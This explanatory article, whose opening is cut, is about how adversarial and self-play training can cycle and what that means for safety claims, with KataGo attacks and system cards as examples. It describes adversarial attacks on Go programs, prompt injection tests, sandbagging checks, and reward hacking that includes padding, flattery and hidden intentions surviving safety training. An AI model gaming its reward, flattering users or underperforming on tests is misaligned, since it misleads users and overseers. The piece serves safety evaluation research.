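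Each figure comes from one training run and 1,000 test games, so a difference of 2.9 points could be chance. Still, current-policy self-play came out ahead against all three scripted opponents, including with a second learning algorithm. However, it collected training examples from all four seats, while training against the scripted player used only one. If checkpoint self-play also used fewer seats, it had less data per game. Patwa didn't test the final policy against its own earlier versions, so the result concerns efficient learning on a short budget and is weak evidence about cycles.

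Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, also found an advantage in training against the latest opponent. They trained wind-farm controllers in an "arms race", where each new controller faced only the latest adversary, which falsified its sensor readings. The best of these controllers was more robust than the best one trained against a pool of all past adversaries. Under the worst attack, it still produced 7.9 percent more power than ordinary operation, while a controller trained on random sensor noise lost 39 percent.

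The arms race also produced the forgetting that pools are supposed to prevent. Performance without an attack fell to its lowest point at the fourth controller and recovered after the sixth, and some later controllers lost other skills. Quick and colleagues got a good controller by testing all the saved ones and choosing the seventh. They chose it by its average performance against the same adversaries they used in the comparison, which favours a controller that did well by luck, and they warn that other random seeds would almost certainly give different results.

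*ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026), a league study, helps explain why results on pools disagree. Its agents learned the two-player card game Exploding Kittens by playing against a mix of snapshots of themselves and fixed opponents, such as agents trained by other algorithms. One recipe had a floor, which required at least 40 percent of draws to come from the fixed opponents. The table compares this recipe with the same recipe without the floor, and with a recipe whose teachers and fixed opponents all came from a single algorithm.

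| Recipe | Win rate of two language models against it | Win rate against a rule-based bot | Average rank among the 20 best agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied pool with floor | 7.3% | 97.3% | 17.7 |
| Varied pool without floor | 14.8% | 95.4% | 14.0 |
| One algorithm, no floor | 11.6% | 93.2% | 5.4 |

The agents trained with the floor were the hardest for outside opponents to beat, but were among the weakest against other trained agents. The language models are the fairest test because the rule-based bot was already in the training pool. The ranking is also biased because nine of the 20 agents came from the single-algorithm recipe, so it partly measures how well an agent plays against that group. Ananda Kumar ran each recipe once with each of two learning algorithms, from a single seed.

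Among these agents, 15 percent of all groups of three formed a ring. Testing pools against other trained agents could therefore lead a developer to choose a different pool than testing them against outsiders would.

### Changing the timing

When two models take turns training, longer turns act like larger steps. In the xy game with h = 0.1 and turns of ten steps, the pair returns to its starting point after six rounds. With turns of 20 steps, the swings grow steadily, and with 21 they nearly double each round.

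Training each side until it stops improving is safe only if each side's best response reacts mildly to the other side. Suppose each player's best response is twice as large as the other's current value, with opposite signs as in the xy game. If both retrain fully at the same moment, their distance from the fixed point doubles every round. If they move only 20 percent of the way, the distance shrinks by 11 percent per round. Moving more than 40 percent of the way makes the swings grow. The halfway retraining in the traffic example uses the same idea, but stronger reactions require smaller moves.

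There is little direct evidence on the best schedule for large models. In EvoLM, the length of the turns had little effect on the final scores. Quick and colleagues also trained their controller and adversary simultaneously, and the adversary came to dominate. But that method ran one simulation at a time instead of six, so the timing wasn't the only difference.

Many systems keep the opponent fixed for short periods. Rho and colleagues changed opponents every 200 updates, and Ananda Kumar's agents faced the same opponent for 64 games. Each period is then ordinary training in a fixed environment, but the cycle can still continue from one period to the next.

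### Games that defeat the remedies

Convergence guarantees are much weaker outside zero-sum games. The impossibility theorem of Milionis and colleagues, described earlier, shows that no learning process converges to exactly the set of Nash equilibria in every game. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) extends this result to approximate equilibria, where no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. For ε up to about 0.09, with payoffs between 0 and 1, there are games in which no learning process converges to exactly the set of these equilibria. This remains true if the games' payoffs change slightly.

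The theorem assumes that the players' next strategies depend only on their current ones, with no randomness. Some random processes reach approximate equilibria, but *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) recounts an older result that limits random processes too. If players react only to the last round, no simple rule can guarantee that they settle on a pure equilibrium, in which no player randomises, in every game that has one.

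The theorem also doesn't apply to a process that moves directly toward one equilibrium, but such a process has to find that equilibrium first. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* conjectures that this difficulty is general. Under the conjecture, if a rule with efficient individual steps converged in every game, even after an enormous number of steps, then finding a Nash equilibrium would be computationally easy, which most researchers doubt.

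Common methods can get trapped even in a zero-sum game if it isn't convex-concave. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020) prove in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* that a broad class of methods can end up in *spurious attractors*, regions that draw in nearby runs but contain no point where the gradients vanish. The xy game gains one if the first player's loss is changed slightly, to xy + ε(½y² − ¼y⁴), and the second player's loss is the negative of that. The gradients still vanish only at the origin, but the origin now repels the pair (x, y), which approaches a limit cycle with a radius of about 1.15. With ε = 0.4, extragradient steps of 0.1 shrink the cycle only to a radius of about 1.

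Optimistic updates can also converge too slowly to be useful. Cai and colleagues construct zero-sum games with two moves per player and a parameter δ. At equilibrium, the first player uses one move with probability 1/(1 + δ), or about 99 percent when δ = 0.01. Under optimistic multiplicative weights, the duality gap can still be large after 1/δ rounds, so no bound that depends only on the number of moves and rounds can guarantee a small gap in all these games. Under optimistic gradient steps, however, the gap after T rounds is at most a constant times 1/√T, and the constant depends only on the size of the game.

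The difference arises because multiplicative weights keep a running total of past payoffs. Early in the run, the first player builds up a large lead for one move. When the second player's strategy passes the equilibrium, the first player should switch, but erasing that lead takes many rounds. Meanwhile the second player moves far past the equilibrium, and another lap begins. The laps shrink very slowly, and the duality gap repeatedly falls and rises. Orabona's theorem guarantees that such a run converges if its steps are small enough, but a developer who saw only the first few laps could reasonably call it a cycle.

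## What cycling means for safety claims about a trained model

The changes described above don't work in every game, so a developer may end up with a model from a run that still cycles. Whether the developer can call that model safe depends on what the claim covers:

- A *checkpoint claim* is about one frozen set of weights, such as "this model refuses to help build weapons".
- A *procedure claim* is about any checkpoint that the training procedure might yield, including those from a slightly longer run or a different seed.
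- A *service claim* is about a system that the developer keeps retraining after release.

Suppose a chatbot's training cycles with a lap of 4,000 steps, and the model is vulnerable to a certain attack during 1,000 consecutive steps of each lap. The developer can check a checkpoint claim by trying the attack on the weights that will ship, and the cycle doesn't affect the result. But if the developer tests a checkpoint from 500 steps earlier, and training stops at a random point in the lap, there is a one-in-eight chance that the tested model resists the attack and the released one doesn't.

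A procedure claim about this attack would be false, because a quarter of the possible stopping points give a vulnerable model. Testing three checkpoints chosen at random would miss this 42 percent of the time, because all three would resist the attack. Four checkpoints spaced 1,000 steps apart always include a vulnerable one.

The claim about the service also fails. If each monthly update adds 1,000 steps, one release in four is vulnerable, and a model that passes the test in January will have a vulnerable successor by April.

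### Four inferences that fail

A developer who has just trained a model against a strong attacker can conclude that it also resists earlier attackers only if the latest attacker still uses the old tactics or the model has retained its defenses against them. In a cycle, both conditions may fail. Suppose attackers rotate through role-play, rare languages and computer code, and in every phase the model resists 99 percent of attacks that use the latest tactic, 90 percent of those that use the one before, and 50 percent of those that use the oldest. A test against the latest attacker always gives 99 percent, although half of the attacks that use the oldest tactic would succeed.

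A bad behaviour that vanishes during training may return if the model has kept the tendency or if something rewards it again. Suppose a policy pads its answers because the reward model favours length. The developer retrains the reward model, and the policy switches to flattery. Padded answers now rarely appear in the training data, so the reward model may gradually start to favour them again. During the flattery phase, the developer could correctly count zero padded answers in 10,000, but that wouldn't show that padding can't return.

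Averaging over training causes a different mistake. Suppose 0.1 percent of answers are harmful for nine tenths of each cycle and 20 percent for the rest. The average is about 2 percent, but no checkpoint has that rate. A checkpoint from the bad phase gives harmful answers about ten times as often as the average.

The average across checkpoints would describe a service that picks a random checkpoint for each conversation. Such a service gives little protection against someone who can try repeatedly. If one checkpoint in ten is vulnerable, an attacker who starts 20 conversations has an 88 percent chance of reaching a vulnerable one.

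Picking the best checkpoint helps only if the test resembles what the model will face. In the made-up table of players who cycle through four styles, someone testing against opponent B1 would select A2, a phase of the cycle that wins 90 percent of games against B1 but only 10 percent against B3.

Chance can also make the selected checkpoint look safer than it is. If 20 checkpoints each have a true failure rate of 5 percent and the developer tests each on 200 prompts, the one with the best score will typically appear to fail on only about 2.5 percent. Retesting it on new prompts would correct this error, but it would correct the bias from choosing a favorable phase of the cycle only if the new prompts also included different kinds of attack.

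### Superhuman Go programs and their attackers

The best-documented case of repeated attack and defence involves KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned by self-play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other networks solely to beat it. KataGo stayed frozen while these attackers trained, and they could query its network to predict its moves. KataGo's strength depends on its number of *visits*, a measure of how much it searches before each move.

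The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13 percent of KataGo's compute and won 99.9 percent of its games when KataGo played without search. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped this attack completely.

Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched version of KataGo. The attacker won 95.7 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, far more than it needs to beat the best humans. It also beat the unpatched version in 97.3 percent of games at that setting. Even at 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the unpatched version lost 72 percent of 50 games.

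The new attacker lures KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures that group. The name *cyclic attack* refers to the shape of the stones, not to cycles in training.

The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and human amateurs easily beat the attacker, so the three form a cycle. This fits poorly with the spinning-top hypothesis, which predicts few cycles among the strongest players. However, a cycle among three existing players doesn't show that training itself cycles.

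KataGo's weaknesses changed during training. An attack that worked on the latest version also worked on a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through training, but not on a much earlier one. An attack on that much earlier checkpoint didn't work well on the later ones. A test of one checkpoint can therefore be a poor guide to another, even without evidence that old weaknesses return.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 test games. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the updated program, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits. The weakness had seemed to disappear because the original attacker could no longer exploit it.

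In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: KataGo's training on selected positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different kind of network. The table shows how often attackers won at different levels of search, and it includes the earlier results. A dash means the main results don't include that combination.

| Program | Attacker | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
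|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original cyclic attacker | – | 97% | – |
| KataGo, May 2023, selected positions | Retrained cyclic attacker | – | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023, selected positions | "Gift" attacker | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023, selected positions | Retrained cyclic attacker | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, selected positions | Retrained cyclic attacker | – | 75% | 56% |
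| KataGo after nine rounds | Attacker from the ninth round | – | 59% | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New "atari" attacker | 81% | 4% | – |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New "stalling" attacker | 91% | 5% | – |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attacker | – | – | 78% |

The gift attacker used a new trick that made KataGo give away two stones for no good reason. The other attackers used some form of the cyclic attack. The rise from 65 to 75 percent between December 2023 and May 2024 doesn't show that KataGo's defence got worse, because the attackers were different.

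### Cycling or incomplete coverage?

The nine rounds are the closest thing here to a test for cycling. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo until its win rate against the latest attacker stopped improving. KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against that attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo.

With at least 16 visits, each new version of KataGo usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all earlier attackers. New attackers also usually beat earlier versions of KataGo. This is the pattern of historical progress, with no sign that old weaknesses were returning. The defended program still lost to new attackers, which suggests that its training covered the possible attacks incompletely rather than cycling.

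The new attacks differed mainly in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. People find these differences minor and can defend against all the variants in much the same way, but KataGo's defence against one variant didn't work well against others.

KataGo's training data still included games from all the earlier rounds, which gave it something like a pool of past opponents. The experiment therefore can't show whether KataGo would have forgotten its defences without those games. The attackers' old games, by contrast, dropped out of their training data after one round, yet the attackers could still beat earlier versions of KataGo. The experiment also can't rule out a cycle longer than its nine rounds.

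The defence helped most when KataGo searched more. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page with sample games from the study, reports that both new attackers almost stopped winning at 4,096 visits. It adds that changing one of KataGo's default settings for passing defeats the stalling attacker, but training against the changed setting would probably have produced a different attacker. The defence helped little at low search levels. After about 500 GPU-days of training, the atari attacker won more than 60 percent of games at 256 visits, sooner than the original attacker learned to beat the undefended program.

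The defence also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended version from 2022 won 66 percent of games against the version that had gone through nine rounds. A safety evaluation that counted only wins against known attackers would have missed this drop in strength.

Later work has reduced the cyclic weakness without showing that it is gone. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined two types of network layer and cut the old attacker's estimated chance of success from 70 to 24 percent. The estimates come from 24 recorded games, so a new attacker might do better. Both networks in the comparison had learned from human games, which suggests that the weakness can occur without self-play, although Tseng and colleagues had considered self-play a likely cause.

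The same pattern appears outside Go. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks on a neural network that helps correct errors in quantum computers. Retraining the network cut the original attacker's success rate from 91.2 to 16.2 percent. A new attacker then succeeded mostly by exploiting a different weak point. One round of retraining can't show whether the first weakness would return if the network were then retrained against the new attacker.

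*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) followed attacking and defending robot programs for eight generations and found "recurrent failures". Recurrent failures alone don't establish a cycle, because a failure can also recur if nobody ever fixed it. The paper recommends testing new programs against historical opponents, which would help distinguish cycling from failures that were never fixed.

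### Three replies

A frozen model can't cycle, so a claim about a checkpoint can hold even if the training run never settles. But freezing a model also preserves its weaknesses, and attackers can keep adapting. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned the cyclic attack from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 percent of games without help from a computer. Freezing one version also doesn't prevent cycling when the next is trained.

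Stopping the cycle wouldn't make the model safe, because a model at equilibrium can still give harmful answers. Liu and colleagues' theorem about attackers and defenders, for example, relies on a reward model to score safety. Suppose the reward model can't detect harmful answers in one language. The defender could then give such answers at equilibrium, because it would lose no reward by giving them and the attacker would gain none by asking for them. The actual training also adds rewards for things like formatting, so it isn't exactly the zero-sum game in the theorem.

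Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that policies and their evaluators often converge on "shared blind spots". A steady score can therefore mean that the evaluator and the model have settled on the same mistake. Settling also does not prove that a run has reached equilibrium, as the stable GAN end points showed. The paper also cites evidence that some learned misbehaviour, including hiding intentions, can survive later safety training.

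The third reply is that a model can behave well without being at equilibrium. KataGo is highly exploitable, but it is still an excellent opponent for nearly everyone who plays normally. In some games, players earn more in a cycle than at equilibrium. If a chatbot's rate of harmful answers swings between 0.1 and 0.3 percent, the claim that it stays below 0.5 percent is true throughout the cycle, but the developer has to measure the whole cycle to know this. The reply is also much weaker when someone has a reason to look for the rare failures, as attackers do.

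### Evidence that would support a claim

The three kinds of claim need different evidence:

| Claim | Models to test | When to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint claim | The exact weights in the release, with the same instructions and filters | When any of these change |
| Procedure claim | Evenly spaced checkpoints from at least one full lap, in several runs with different seeds | When the procedure changes |
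| Service claim | Every release, plus checkpoints from the retraining between releases | Before each release |

For a claim about the training procedure, the gap between tested checkpoints should be shorter than the briefest bad phase the developer wants to catch. Testing over two full cycles is better than testing over one, because it also shows whether the bad phase returns at the same point in the cycle.

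The report should include the failure rate in the worst phase as well as the average. This takes more testing than evaluating a single checkpoint. If a model produces no failures in 3,000 independent trials, the developer can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate on such trials is below 0.1 percent. Making the same claim about ten phases at once takes about 5,300 trials per phase, again with no failures. If there are failures, the developer should run new trials on the phase that looks worst.

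After nine rounds, KataGo usually beat archived attackers but still lost to new ones, so developers need to test against both. The same is true for language models. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), a defender failed against 11.3 percent of attacks from the attacker model it had trained with, but against 25.3 percent of attacks from GCG, a method not used in its training.

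The result of a new attack means little without knowing how much compute was used to train the attacker. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring a program's robustness by the least compute needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games. A successful attack gives an upper limit on this number, but a failed attack gives no lower limit. For KataGo after nine rounds, the atari attacker shows that winning most games at 512 visits takes at most 5 percent of the compute used to train the defended program.

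Another proposed standard doesn't depend on equilibrium. A system is *human-robust* in a given setting if there is never a point where an ordinarily skilled person could take over and reliably do much better. None of the defended Go programs met this standard, since even amateurs know how to save the threatened stones. Developers could apply the same idea to an assistant that makes mistakes an ordinary employee would avoid, although "much better" is harder to define outside a game with winners and losers.

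A search for failures should cover many situations, because an attacker that finds one reliable trick may stop looking for others. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes such a search for failures in TiZero, a frozen football-playing program. The search divided the pitch into 160 areas and, for each area and each of several reference players, kept the situation in which TiZero fell furthest short of that player. Repeating this search on checkpoints from a full cycle would show whether the weak areas move and later return.

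For a service claim, the developer should keep every attack that has ever worked and run it against each new release, along with some new attacks. The developer also needs to decide in advance what to do if a release fails. If the developer always retrains against the attack that just succeeded, the tests become part of the reactive environment and could help sustain a cycle.

### What developers report in system cards

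Developers publish some of this information in *system cards* or *model cards*, documents that describe a model and its safety tests. xAI says in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) that it ran all the evaluations on "a near-final release checkpoint". The gap between that checkpoint and the released model may be harmless if little changed in between, but in a cycling run the developer would need to show that little changed.

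xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) is closer to what a checkpoint claim needs. xAI evaluated the model's safety throughout training and reports results "on the final deployed checkpoint unless otherwise stated". But outside testers examined how it refuses requests using "an early snapshot", so their results don't directly support a claim about the released weights.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic generally tests several snapshots during training to assess whether a model has dangerous capabilities. It bases its decision on "the production release candidate and the trends we observed leading up to it". Those trends could reveal cycling if the snapshots are close enough together and span a full cycle. Unless otherwise noted, however, the card's published results come from the final snapshot. The card also covers one form of testing with fresh opponents,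 in which adaptive attackers try to plant malicious instructions in what the model reads.

Anthropic has also compared snapshots for specific behaviours. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes a description of a check for *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly on a test). The check used 1,000 transcripts from several sources, including two partly trained snapshots and the final model. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic manually examined cases where scores fell sharply between earlier and later checkpoints. Examining those drops is a sensible way to look for swings, but two partly trained snapshots are too few to trace a cycle. For an earlier model, Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5* quotes Anthropic's finding that a habit of exploiting loopholes "persisted across multiple evaluation checkpoints". This finding is more informative than a result from one checkpoint because it shows that the behaviour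 wasn't limited to a single moment in training.

Models also change after release. OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.6* card that it is "continually iterating on our models". The card's scores for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards. A safety result therefore applies to the particular snapshot tested, even if the product keeps the same name.

A new release can also perform worse on safety than the one before it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* card reports "some regressions" in responses to users who discuss suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely addressed them by changing the model's instructions in the Anthropic app, so a claim about the app may not apply to the same weights elsewhere. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made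 it less certain. Neither change is evidence of a cycle, but both show why a developer has to reassess a service claim at each release.

None of these statements commits a developer to testing a full cycle, reporting the worst snapshot or replaying archived attackers. Reporting the worst snapshot could take little extra work for developers who already run their safety tests on several snapshots, because they could publish its score alongside the final one.
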